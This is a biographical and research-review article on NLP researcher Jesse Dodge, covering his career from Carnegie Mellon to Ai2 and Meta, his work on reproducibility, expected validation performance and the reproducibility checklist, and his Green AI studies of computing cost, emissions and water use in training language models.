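# Jesse Dodge: career and research, from Carnegie Mellon to Ai2 and Meta

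## Education, employers, collaborators and awards

Jesse Dodge is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), which builds and studies computer systems that handle human language. He is a research scientist in Meta Superintelligence Labs, an AI research division of Facebook's parent company. From 2019 to 2025 he worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, and he published most of his research in those years.

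NLP covers automatic translation, conversational agents, question answering and much else, according to the syllabus of a University of Washington course on which Dodge once assisted. Most of the field now works with language models, which are programs that learn from examples of text to predict which word or piece of a word comes next. A model that does this well enough can also write, translate and answer questions. Developers train language models in stages. The first and usually the largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Later stages adapt the model to particular uses.

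The late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014 to do AI research for the common good. It had roughly 200 staff in March 2026, according to GeekWire, which is small compared with the companies that train the best-known models, but it publishes far more than most of them do. GeekWire noted that Ai2 releases the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data, code and evaluation tools for each of its main models, so that outsiders can inspect and rebuild them. The main example is OLMo, the family of language models Dodge worked on.

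### Education

Dodge began research as an undergraduate with Luke Zettlemoyer, a University of Washington professor who is now also a senior research director at Meta. Dodge's biography does not name his undergraduate university, but it was almost certainly Washington, which *Detecting Visual Text* (Dodge, Goyal and colleagues, 2012) lists as his affiliation.

In 2011 he joined the vision and language team at JSALT, a summer research workshop on speech and language technology. Three papers on images and their descriptions followed in 2012. The same ten people co-wrote all three, two of which had one additional author. One of the papers, *Midge* (Mitchell, Dodge and colleagues, 2012), presented a system that writes image descriptions from the output of computer vision detectors.

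*Detecting Visual Text* lists Dodge as first author. It deals with photo captions, which often mention things that the photo does not show. The word "car" in a caption may refer to a car in the picture, or to the car in which the photographer was sitting. Training an object recognizer on captioned photos requires telling these cases apart. The team counted a phrase as visual if you could cut out part of the image, paste it into another image, and have a third person describe the cut-out in the same way. By that test, about 70% of the noun phrases in their Flickr captions were visual. Annotators who had to imagine the picture from the caption alone reached 91% agreement with the labels from people who had seen it. Dodge later returned to the question of what a dataset contains, on a much larger scale, at Ai2.

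Dodge began his PhD in 2013 at the Language Technologies Institute of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. His advisor was Noah A. Smith, who moved from Carnegie Mellon to the University of Washington in 2015. Dodge's degree is from Carnegie Mellon, but he spent much of the doctorate in Seattle as a visiting student. In spring 2016 he was the teaching assistant for Smith's advanced NLP course there. Smith's November 2022 CV dates Dodge's thesis proposal to February 23, 2018 and his defense to May 8, 2020.

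Dodge spent about 21 months of his seven-year doctorate with employers outside the university. For six months in 2015 he was an intern at Facebook AI Research in New York, where he worked under Jason Weston and Antoine Bordes and built two datasets about movies. In the summer of 2018 he was an intern at Google AI, on the team that worked on MorphNet, a method for trimming and reshaping neural networks. He then spent all of 2019 at Ai2.

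### Ai2 and the move to Meta

Dodge was on the AllenNLP team at Ai2, where he helped write *Green AI* in 2019, a paper on the growing amount of computation used in the field. He returned to Ai2 as a postdoc after his doctorate and was still one in February 2021, when he and a co-author discussed the paper in the Practical AI podcast episode *Green AI* (2021). Smith's curriculum vitae listed him as a research scientist by November 2022, and the biography gives a later title, senior research scientist.

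His last roles at the institute were on OLMo. He led the team that evaluated the models, and he was research lead for Playground, the site where anyone can try Ai2's recent models. Playground includes OLMoTrace, a tool that matches a model's output with passages in its training data.

Alongside these jobs, Dodge helped organize conferences, which matter more than journals in NLP because most researchers publish there and nearly everyone has to follow their submission rules. He created a reproducibility checklist that several conferences required authors to complete. He helped organize the ML Reproducibility Challenge from 2020 to 2022 and was a reproducibility chair of NAACL 2022, the conference of the North American computational linguistics association. He was also an area chair, overseeing reviewing in one subject, for the "Green NLP" tracks of two conferences in 2021, and senior area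 chair for efficient methods at a third. These posts let him push for better reporting and more efficient methods through the review process as well as in papers.

Dodge left Ai2 in 2025. Meta had announced its new division that summer, and Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, reported on July 1 that Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, would lead it. Jackson counted eleven recruits from other companies, seven of them from OpenAI. Dodge joined later, as he was still saying that he "will be joining Meta" after OLMoTrace had won a prize at that summer's ACL, the main NLP conference. He has since described himself as a research scientist in the new division. He had also worked for Meta for half of 2015, when it was called Facebook.

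Little is public about his work there. He lists the same research interests as he did at Ai2, with OLMo still the leading example. As of September 2026, his ACL Anthology author page, *Jesse Dodge*, listed no papers from 2026. This is weak evidence that he is publishing less, because the Anthology leaves out the big machine learning conferences, where much of his recent work appeared. His biography and his entry in dblp, *Jesse Dodge*, still give Ai2 as his employer. dblp is a widely used index of computer science papers.

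### Collaborators

Smith is Dodge's most consistent co-author. Their joint papers run from 2014, around Dodge's first year as a doctoral student, to 2025, his last year at Ai2. For much of that time they also both worked at Ai2, where Smith became senior director of NLP research in 2018 while remaining a professor at Washington. GeekWire reported that Smith was still at Ai2 in 2026, leading a $152 million project to build open AI models for science, with support from the US National Science Foundation and the chip maker Nvidia.

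Roy Schwartz arrived in Seattle in 2016 as a postdoc with Smith and later became a research scientist at both the university and Ai2. He and Dodge wrote about how to report experiments and how to make models cheaper to run, and they are listed first and second on *Green AI*. On the Practical AI podcast, they said they came to that paper for different reasons. Schwartz worried about the environment, while Dodge put more weight on inequality, since only a small part of the research community could afford the most expensive experiments. Schwartz moved to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in the summer of 2020 and was a senior lecturer there at the time of the podcast. He and Dodge continued to publish together, including a study of the carbon emissions of cloud computing in 2022 and a survey of efficient methods in 2023.

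Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of Ai2, who left that post in 2022, was the fourth author of *Green AI*. He and Dodge also worked on Delphi, a study of machine moral judgment that appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Dodge lists coverage of it in *The New York Times*, *Wired* and *The Guardian*, among others, unusually wide press attention for one of his papers. He was the seventh of its 18 authors and did not lead the study.

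The teams became much larger with OLMo. Dirk Groeneveld is the first author of the paper that introduced the models, and Luca Soldaini is the first author of the paper on Dolma, the text Ai2 trained them on. Groeneveld had worked with Dodge as early as 2021, on a study of the contents of a widely used web dataset, and Soldaini co-wrote several later papers on training data with him. Iz Beltagy, the second author of the OLMo paper, also contributed to Dolma. Beltagy and Dodge had earlier written a 2022 paper with four others on training language models in stages of growing size. Their latest joint papers in dblp are from 2024.

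Much of this group has since left Ai2. In March 2026 Ali Farhadi, its chief executive since July 2023, announced his resignation, and Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, became interim chief executive. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale and that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." Later that spring GeekWire counted at least ten former Ai2 people on Mustafa Suleyman's Superintelligence team at Microsoft, including Farhadi, Groeneveld, Soldaini, former chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht and research leader Hanna Hajishirzi. Beltagy was not on the list. Seven of the ten had written papers with Dodge.

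Money seems to have played a part in the departures beyond the cost of computing. People with knowledge of the matter told GeekWire that Ai2's main backer, a foundation created under Allen's instructions, had stopped giving the institute an overall annual budget and now funded it proposal by proposal. Hilf had said in March that work on OLMo would continue and that all programs planned for 2026 had full funding. Ai2 described "a small number of departures" and pointed to a new computing cluster as a sign of momentum, but GeekWire reported that those who left included the core of the OLMo effort, which is hard to reconcile with a small loss. None of this explains Dodge's move, because he left the year before for a different company, and the reasons Hilf gave were about Farhadi and the institute.

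### Awards

Papers Dodge co-authored have won five awards, and conferences have selected five more as spotlights. An award goes to one paper or a handful at a conference, whereas a large conference may give spotlights to hundreds of papers that reviewers rated near the top of those submitted or accepted.

All ten honors went to papers with between 6 and 43 authors, and Dodge is first author on none of them. He is last author on four, OLMoTrace and three of the spotlights, a position the field usually gives to the senior researcher who guided the work. He was second author on the two early papers. His position on the OLMo paper, which has 43 authors, and the Dolma paper, which has 36, is a weak indication of how much he contributed.

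**Paper awards**

| Year | Venue | Award | Work | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | NAACL | Best Student Paper | *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons* | 6 |
| 2022 | ACL | Ten-year Test of Time | *Midge* (published 2012) | 10 |
| 2024 | ACL | Best Theme Paper | *OLMo* | 43 |
| 2024 | ACL | Best Resource Paper | *Dolma* | 36 |
| 2025 | ACL | Best Demo Paper | *OLMoTrace* | 30 |

**Conference spotlights**

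| Year | Venue | Standing, where given | Work | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ICLR (machine learning) | Top 5% | *What's In My Big Data?* | 13 |
| 2025 | ICLR | Top 5% | *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* | 6 |
| 2025 | COLM (language models) | 12th-highest review score | *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* | 10 |
| 2025 | NeurIPS (machine learning), main track | Top 3.2% | *Signal and Noise* | 8 |
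| 2025 | NeurIPS, datasets and benchmarks track | – | *SciArena* | 18 |

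## Doctoral research and the reproducibility checklist

Two of the prize-winning papers, *Midge* and the one on retrofitting, predate Dodge's work on how researchers run and report their experiments. That work took up much of the second half of his doctorate and led to the reproducibility checklist.

### Early projects

Midge starts from the output of an object detector, a list of things that may be in a photo, each with a confidence score, a position and attributes such as "blue" or "wooden". These lists contain many mistakes. An earlier system inserted them into a template and described one photo of people at a table in five sentences about rusty persons, a rusty bottle and a colorful dining table. Mitchell and colleagues parsed the captions of 700,000 Flickr photos to learn which adjectives, verbs and prepositions people use with which nouns, and in what order they tend to mention things.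 Midge puts the detected objects in a natural order and adds only words that fit both the detector's output and the noun. It described the same photo as "people with a bottle at the table". It still made some mistakes, such as "a black bicycle at the sky".

Retrofitting adjusts word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in an NLP system. Programs usually learn these vectors from which words occur near each other in text, so they miss relations that a thesaurus lists. In *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014) moved the vectors of related words closer together after training, using resources such as WordNet, a hand-built database of synonyms and other word relations. In their set-up, each step replaces a word's vector with the midpoint between its original vector and the average of its related words' current vectors. Including the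 original vector keeps the result from drifting too far from what was learned from text. Ten rounds were enough, and 100,000 words took about five seconds.

Using links from an automatically built database of paraphrases raised one widely used set of word vectors from 85.3% to 96.0% on a test of choosing synonyms. But the same vectors lost 13.6 points on grammatical analogies such as "walking is to walked" when the links came from WordNet's synonyms, presumably because a list of synonyms contains nothing about tense.

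As an intern at Facebook, Dodge helped build the Movie Dialog dataset, introduced in *Evaluating Prerequisite Qualities for Learning End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2015). It separately tests whether a conversational system can answer factual questions about films, recommend films to suit a user, hold a short conversation that mixes the two, and pick out the most likely reply in a Reddit discussion. A joint version combines all four. His later internship at Google was closer to his subsequent research, since the MorphNet team worked on fitting neural networks into a fixed computing budget.

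### Expected validation performance

Before training a model, a researcher has to choose its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Because nobody knows the best values in advance, researchers usually try many, score each resulting model on validation data held out for this purpose, and keep the best one. The best of 50 attempts will usually beat the best of 5, even if the method is the same. A lab that tunes its own method for weeks and a rival's for an afternoon can therefore report an improvement that comes entirely from the tuning.

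In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed that researchers report expected validation performance, the best score to expect after a given number of trials. Researchers would plot it as a curve, from one trial up to the number they ran. This requires no extra experiments, because they already have the scores and normally discard all but the highest.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, as they are when a computer picks the settings at random. The best of n trials is no higher than some score v only if all n trials are, and the probability of that is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ, where V is the score of a single trial. Subtracting the probability that all n fall strictly below v leaves the probability that the best is exactly v. The expected best score is then a weighted sum over the observed scores:

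E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

Suppose a method has three equally likely scores, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. With one trial, the expected best score is the average, 0.800. With two trials, the better score is 0.70 with probability 1/9, 0.80 with probability 3/9 and 0.90 with probability 5/9, so the expected best is 0.844. With three, the probabilities are 1/27, 7/27 and 19/27, and the expected best is 0.867, almost seven points higher than with one trial, even though the method is the same.

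*A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) had already proposed reporting the expected best of n runs, and other researchers had approximated this value by resampling their scores many times. Dodge and colleagues replaced the resampling with an exact formula and showed that the choice of budget could change published conclusions.

In their simplest case, they ran 50 random trials each of two programs that sort sentences from film reviews into five grades, from very negative to very positive. One program used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, on word counts. The other was a convolutional neural network. By the usual practice of comparing best results, the network was better, with a validation accuracy of 40.5% against 39.8%. But logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy until the budget exceeded about 10 trials. It also trained in under two seconds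 on an ordinary processor, while the network took 39 seconds on a graphics card.

In another case, Dodge's advisor Smith and two co-authors had found that ELMo, a pretrained model that supplies word vectors, worked better if researchers left it fixed than if they kept training it on the new task. Dodge's team reached the same conclusion for time budgets between about six hours and a day. With ten days, further training worked better. With less than two hours, older and simpler vectors worked better than ELMo.

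Researchers can also use the curves in reverse, to estimate how much tuning went into a published score. For BiDAF, a question-answering model, the expected score matched the published one only after 55 trials, or about 18 days on one graphics card, and the original paper had reported no such budget. On SciTail, a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the published scores corresponded to 2 trials for the simplest baseline and 20 for the model that the dataset's creators proposed, which suggests that the baseline got too little tuning. These estimates are rough because Dodge's team had to guess the ranges of settings that the original researchers had searched.

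Equal numbers of trials would not make every comparison fair, because researchers know from years of experience which hyperparameter ranges work well for popular models, but not for new ones. The formula also does not suit tuning by hand, in which people choose each setting based on the last result. Reported budgets still help readers interpret a comparison. If the model with the smaller budget wins, tuning it more will not overturn the result, but if the model with the larger budget wins, readers cannot tell whether the model or the extra tuning made the difference.

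*Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019) restated the formula's derivation because the original equations contained inaccuracies. Raphael Tang and colleagues identified a more serious problem in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020). They showed that the estimate is biased, coming out too low on average, because the formula treats a handful of observed scores as the whole range of possible scores and allows the same one to come up twice. Tang's alternative counts only sets of different trials. If a researcher had observed only the three scores in the example, it would give 0.867 for two trials and 0.900 for three.

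In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues accepted the point about bias but argued that variance also matters, because an estimator that is right on average may still vary widely from one set of experiments to the next. In simulations with 30 trials, Tang's estimator had no bias but the highest variance, while the 2019 formula had the lowest mean squared error, which combines bias and variance. The team also ran 100 real trials of each of two text classifiers and repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 trials from them. In these samples, Tang's estimator ranked the worse model higher more often than the 2019 formula did.

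This result counts more against ordinary practice than against Tang. When n equals the number of trials run, the unbiased estimate is the highest observed score, which is what most papers report. So in this test, comparing best scores was the less reliable way to choose a model. However, the test covered only one pair of models on one dataset, and with 100 trials the estimators gave much the same curves.

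### Random seeds and the dissertation

Luck can come from random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, as well as from tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) kept every hyperparameter fixed and changed only the seeds. They fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model then very widely used by NLP researchers, by training it further for particular tasks. One seed set the starting weights of the final layer, which holds 0.0006% of the model's parameters, and another set the order of the training examples. They ran every combination of 25 seeds of each kind on each of three small datasets, and of 15 of each kind on a larger one, for 2,100 runs in all.

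| Task | Earlier published BERT results | Best run | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 88.0 and 90.7 | 91.4 | 6.1 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 70.0 and 70.4 | 77.3 | 6.9 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 60.6 and 62.1 | 67.6 | 10.1 |
| SST (is a film review positive?) | 92.5 and 93.2 | 95.1 | 0.3 |

All scores are on validation data, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On MRPC, BERT with a lucky seed beat the published results of three newer models, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Some runs on the small datasets failed, doing little better than always guessing the most common answer, which accounts for part of the spread in scores. Starting weights and data order mattered about equally. Oddly, one set of starting weights was the best of 25 on both RTE and CoLA and second on MRPC.

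The best runs' scores overstate how good BERT is. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so a gain of seven points amounts to about 19 more correct answers, and picking the highest of 625 scores on such a small set will favor runs that happened to suit those examples. This supports the paper's main point that a gap of a few points between two published models may mean very little. The team also found that they could often identify weak runs early, so a researcher could start many runs, stop the worst ones and get a better result with the same amount of computation.

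Dodge finished his doctorate that spring with the dissertation *Towards Efficient and Reproducible Natural Language Processing*. It treats efficiency and reproducibility as connected problems, arguing that the computation behind a result is part of the evidence for it, so researchers should report how much they used and look for methods that need less.

### The NLP Reproducibility Checklist

*Show Your Work* ended with a list of things to report, which extended one that Joelle Pineau had drawn up for machine learning conferences. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen experimental papers from EMNLP 2018, another major NLP conference, against the list. None reported everything on it. While 74% gave at least some of their best hyperparameter values, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched. About 30% shared code.

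The list grew into the NLP Reproducibility Checklist, which EMNLP introduced in 2020 and NAACL, ACL and EMNLP used in 2021. Dodge writes in *about me* that five conferences have used it. When submitting a paper, authors had to mark each of up to 19 items "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to show whether they had included the information, but they did not have to include it. For any experiment, the items covered a clear description of the model, a link to the code, the hardware, the running time, the number of parameters and the validation scores. For experiments that involved tuning, they also covered the hyperparameter ranges, the number of trials and the method of choosing values. The items on datasets covered their size, how they were split and cleaned, where to download them and how any new data was collected.

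In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) analyzed the checklist answers for 10,405 submissions to the four conferences of 2020 and 2021. Two of the three had helped to introduce the checklist they were evaluating. Of the answers, 62.7% were "yes". Reporting seemed to have risen on eight of ten items since the 50 papers from 2018, but it hardly changed from one conference to the next. At two of the conferences, 77% of reviewers found the checklist somewhat or very useful.

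Only 45.9% of submissions claimed to link to their code, although this was the checklist item most closely tied to reviewers' ratings of reproducibility, with a gap of 0.30 on a five-point scale. About 44.5% of submissions had collected new data, and conferences accepted these 5.1 percentage points less often than the rest. Of the new-data submissions that answered both relevant questions, nearly one in eleven neither shared the data nor described its collection. Conferences still accepted 28.9% of those, compared with 39.4% of all submissions.

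Submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This correlation doesn't show that ticking more boxes, or even reporting more details, gets a paper accepted, since careful researchers may both write better papers and report more. At the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2019, a "yes" on nearly all the items about experiments went with a lower acceptance rate than average. In the NLP data, submissions with and without code had almost the same chance of acceptance. The 664 submissions with "yes" for every item did worse than average at all four conferences. Magnusson and colleagues suspected that some of these authors had clicked through the form without reading it.

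Self-reported checklist answers do not make results reproducible. At NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but the figure fell to 27.7% when counting only those for which at least one reviewer confirmed the claim. Magnusson and colleagues estimated that if NLP authors exaggerated to the same degree, the true rate was about 33%. Dodge's team had found a rate of 30% by hand in 2018, though they looked at published papers, whose authors had had more time to tidy up their code. Some of the apparent improvement since the checklist was introduced may therefore be only in what authors report.

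Dodge and Smith introduced the checklist to improve reporting. Better reporting makes it possible for someone to repeat an experiment, but only repeating it can show whether the results hold. *Reproducibility Beyond the Research Community* (2022) describes one such test in an introductory NLP class. The organizers divided the students into three groups by skill level and asked each group to reproduce the results of three papers. The students' technical skill made little difference to how well they did, which suggests that much depends on what the original researchers provide. The organizers had chosen papers they could reproduce themselves, so the test does not show how many NLP papers can be reproduced.

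ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main NLP conferences, has since replaced the list with the Responsible NLP Checklist, which Dodge helped create. It covers reproducibility, ethics and the responsible use of data. The current version has 23 questions, including some on the risks of the work, the pay and consent of human participants, and the use of AI assistants. A section on experiments still covers computing budgets and hyperparameters. Authors must now point to the relevant part of the paper when they answer "yes" to a detailed question, and explain why when they answer "no". Magnusson, Smith and Dodge had also called for conferences to publish the answers, and EMNLP did so for its accepted papers in 2025.

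Publishing the answers let outsiders check how seriously authors took the form. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) examined 73,922 answers from that conference. In its main track, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were blank or no more than ten words long, and 6% of checklists contained contradictory answers. Length is a crude test, since "we did not use human participants" is a good answer in six words, and only about a tenth of the explanations were blank. Still, many authors made little effort even though they knew their answers would be public. The questions on experiments, the part closest to Dodge's original list, had the fewest poor explanations.

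### A track for refutations

Authors complete a checklist before publication, so it cannot help once a conference has accepted a paper that turns out to be wrong. Journals can correct or retract articles, but the big machine learning conferences generally have no equivalent. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own reviewing standards and links from each critique to the paper it criticizes. Dodge is one of its 14 authors.

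One of their examples, which would have fit in *Show Your Work*, is a paper that presented a new training algorithm as better than the standard one. Another researcher found that the standard one had been poorly tuned, but he published the finding only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value it. The proposed track would also accept critiques of results that are reproducible but rest on an unrealistic assumption. Existing efforts such as the ML Reproducibility Challenge mostly leave out such critiques.

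Schaeffer and colleagues answered the objection that strong refutations already get into the main conferences by arguing that reviewers are often indifferent to the paper being criticized or have ties to it. To address the risk of petty or hostile submissions, they proposed rejecting those that pick at minor details and letting the original authors respond. They also acknowledged that refutations can be wrong, citing one whose authors had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments.

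They acknowledged that much of their case rests on anecdotes, because little peer-reviewed evidence exists on what happens to criticism after publication. Finding reviewers for the new track would also be difficult. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, and the proposal describes a shortage of qualified reviewers. Refutations need especially careful review, since a mistake could unfairly damage someone's reputation, and the track would have to draw on the same overstretched reviewers.

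## Green AI and measuring the cost of AI research

Dodge wanted researchers to report how much computation they used, and he thought that many of them were using too much. He said in the Practical AI episode that when he began his doctorate in 2013, he could often run experiments on a used laptop and train a model in minutes. By 2019, many models did not fit on one graphics card, or GPU, the chip that does most of the computation in training neural networks.

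### The Green AI paper

Dodge and Schwartz started discussing this trend at Ai2 in 2019. In the middle of that year, Emma Strubell and two colleagues at the University of Massachusetts estimated that one very expensive experiment, in which a computer searched through thousands of model designs, emitted about as much carbon dioxide as five cars do in their lifetimes. Schwartz had already wondered about the field's total impact, and said on the podcast that he was sad to see his intuition confirmed. Dodge, whose main concern was inequality, questioned whether experiments open only to "the 1% of the research community" deserved the same standing as work based on a good idea.

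Smith and Etzioni joined them as co-authors. The four put *Green AI* online in July 2019, and the magazine *Communications of the ACM* published it in 2020. In it, they used "Red AI" for research that improves accuracy by using massive computation, and "Green AI" for research that gets new results without using more computation, and ideally while using less. They wanted reviewers to judge efficiency alongside accuracy.

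Their account of where the cost comes from fits in one line:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

The computational cost of a published result R is proportional to E × D × H, where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. Suppose a lab's model takes 1 unit of computation per example, and the lab runs 10 experiments on 1,000 examples each. The total is 10,000 units. A rival lab whose model takes twice as much computation per example, with ten times the data and five times as many experiments, uses 2 × 10,000 × 50 = 1,000,000 units, or 100 times as much. The relation is a simplification because it leaves out repeated passes through the data and assumes every experiment takes the same amount of computation.

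Extra computation brings smaller and smaller gains in accuracy. ResNeXt, the successor to the leading image recognizer ResNet, took almost 35% more computation per image and improved accuracy by 0.5%. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues also sampled 60 papers from three top conferences to see what researchers were aiming for. Accuracy was a main goal of 90% of the papers from ACL, 80% from NeurIPS and 75% from the computer vision conference CVPR. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers argued for a gain in efficiency. If the sample was split evenly, one paper changes a conference's share by five percentage points, but the gap between accuracy and efficiency is too large for that to matter much.

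Researchers need a common unit to compare efficiency. Emissions depend on the local power supply, so the same experiment gives different figures in different places. Electricity use and running time depend on the hardware. The number of parameters doesn't, but some models do far more computation per parameter than others. "Green AI" therefore recommended counting floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications a model performs, because anyone can calculate the number from the model's design and it doesn't depend on the hardware.

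Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, objected to this choice. Most of them worked at Google, where machine learning accounted for 70% to 80% of floating-point operations but at most 15% of energy use. Fetching data from main memory takes roughly 6,000 times as much energy as a single operation, so a model that does more arithmetic can still be faster. *Green AI* had acknowledged that the count ignores memory. The objection is a good reason not to use the count as a measure of energy, but the count is still useful for comparing methods from labs with different machines. In later studies, Dodge measured electricity directly, and by 2021 he was advising researchers to "just report something".

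Dodge and his co-authors did not want people to stop building large models. They described Green AI as an option, not a mandate, wrote that Red AI had made valuable contributions, and called the release of trained models "a green success" because it saves others from having to train them again.

One of the podcast hosts compared the field with particle physics, where researchers accept that some experiments need CERN. Dodge answered that AI researchers can build cheap comparisons into expensive experiments. A team that spends $1 million on training, for example, could spend another $10,000 testing the model at earlier stages, so that people with small budgets would have something to compare their own methods with. Such comparisons help only up to a point, because *Show Your Work* had found that the method that performs best on a small budget may not perform best on a large one.

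### Unequal access to computing power

A survey later gave some support to Dodge's remark about the 1%. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto et al., 2023), with Dodge as last author, reports a July 2021 survey of 312 NLP researchers. Of the 229 who estimated how many GPUs they could use, 62% had fewer than eight, while 15 people together had 85.6% of the total. In the previous year, 57.4% of respondents had been unable to run an experiment important to a project because they lacked computing power.

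Respondents at large companies reported more GPUs than others, but the differences between pairs of groups were not statistically significant, and a few extreme cases accounted for most of the concentration of GPUs. Researchers at small companies had some of the fewest GPUs but the least trouble running their experiments, so the divide was not simply between companies and universities. Respondents were self-selected, none were from Africa, and the survey predates ChatGPT, so the figures may not describe today's field well.

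### Emissions by place and time

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) showed in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the five-car estimate was 88 times too high, at 284 metric tons instead of 3.2. Google had run the original search, so they could look up what it had used. Strubell's team had assumed older chips and an average data center, which made the estimate about 5 times too high. They had also assumed that Google searched with full-size models, when it had used smaller models as proxies, and this raised the estimate by a further factor of almost 19.

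The correction undermined a figure that had helped motivate *Green AI*, but the paper based its argument on the growth in computation and on who could afford it. Patterson and colleagues agreed that reviewers should consider efficiency and that cheaper training lets more people take part. They also argued that researchers should publish their own energy use, because outsiders easily get it wrong.

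*Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances* (Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that estimates a program's emissions while it runs on rented computers. Strubell and three Microsoft employees were among the co-authors. The team recorded the electricity that GPUs used to train 11 models, in jobs ranging from under half an hour on one GPU to eight days on 256. They multiplied it by the local grid's marginal emissions, the emissions from generating the extra power a new job requires. Their emissions data covered 16 regions of Microsoft's Azure cloud at five-minute intervals throughout 2020.

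The region where a model was trained made the largest difference to its emissions. Training a small version of BERT for 36 hours would emit about 7 kg of carbon dioxide in the cleanest region and 26 kg in the dirtiest. Training a language model with 6 billion parameters would emit an estimated 21 to 78 metric tons, which the team calculated by running 13% of the training and scaling up the result.

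Time of day mattered less than location, and much less for the biggest training runs. Starting a six-hour job at midnight instead of 6 a.m. raised emissions by up to 8% in the central US. In the team's simulations, choosing the best start time within 24 hours cut the emissions of the shortest jobs by about 26% on average, but those of the eight-day job by only 0.5%, because a long job runs through both clean and dirty hours. Pausing the eight-day job when the grid was dirty, and letting it take up to twice as long, cut its emissions by 11.4%. Those are best cases, because the team chose the schedules with full knowledge of that year's emissions and assumed that pausing added no overhead.

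### The full cost of a family of models

The cloud study left out water, the manufacture of the hardware and the trial runs that come before a final model. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) counted all three for Ai2's OLMo models and some unreleased test models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. Dodge was again the last author.

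For each run, the team logged the power use of one server's GPUs several times a second and scaled it up to the whole run. They multiplied the result by the data center's overhead and by the carbon intensity of the local grid. OLMo 2 7B, for example, used 157 megawatt-hours at 0.332 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, which comes to 52 metric tons.

| Stage | Emissions (metric tons of CO₂ equivalent) | Water (thousand liters) |
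|---|---|---|
| Making the hardware | 22 | 5 |
| Development runs | 159 | 843 |
| Final training runs | 312 | 1,921 |
| Total | 493 | 2,769 |

The emissions equal those from a year's energy use in about 98 American homes. The 813 development runs tested choices such as hyperparameters and mixtures of training data. They correspond to H, the term in the *Green AI* relation that developers hardly ever report. These runs emitted half as much as the final runs. If the ratio is similar for other developers, figures that cover only final training leave out about a third of the emissions from running the computers.

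Almost all the water went into generating electricity, because the team's data center cooled its machines without evaporating water. Water use also depended on location. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 13B in Iowa and OLMo 2 7B in Texas. The 13B model used about one and a half times as much electricity as the 7B model but more than four times as much water, mainly because the team estimated that generating a kilowatt-hour consumes far more water in Iowa.

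The totals are lower bounds, since they count only the GPUs' electricity. The hardware figures are especially uncertain because the chipmaker, Nvidia, does not publish its own, so the team used an estimate from an earlier study. The models were also small and trained on modest budgets by the standards of large companies. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B alone accounted for 420 metric tons.

### Efficiency and growing use

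In 2022, Patterson and colleagues predicted that the total carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink within the decade if everyone adopted four practices: efficient model designs, chips made for machine learning, cloud data centers, and locations with clean power. Together, these practices had cut the emissions from training a translation model to a given quality by a factor of 747 in four years. They also reported that machine learning used 10% to 15% of Google's energy in one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, with no upward trend. But Google's total energy use was growing, so the amount used for machine learning was growing too.

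Later evidence on training is mixed but mostly goes against the prediction. *Counting Carbon* (2023) examined 95 models from nine years and found no consistent rise in emissions for each task. Emissions from translation models had peaked in 2019. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) estimated that energy use and emissions grew exponentially from 2013 to 2025, based on 234 notable models. Emissions still rose in a simulation where electricity became 25% cleaner every year from 2019. The paper put emissions from training GPT-4 at about 15,000 metric tons, some 30 times the total for Ai2's models.

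Developers used the efficiency gains to train bigger models. Patterson's 747-fold saving assumes that model quality stays the same, but companies compete to improve it. Morand and colleagues see a possible rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to more use. Their data can't establish this, because chip efficiency and model size rose over the same years and developers might have built larger models anyway.

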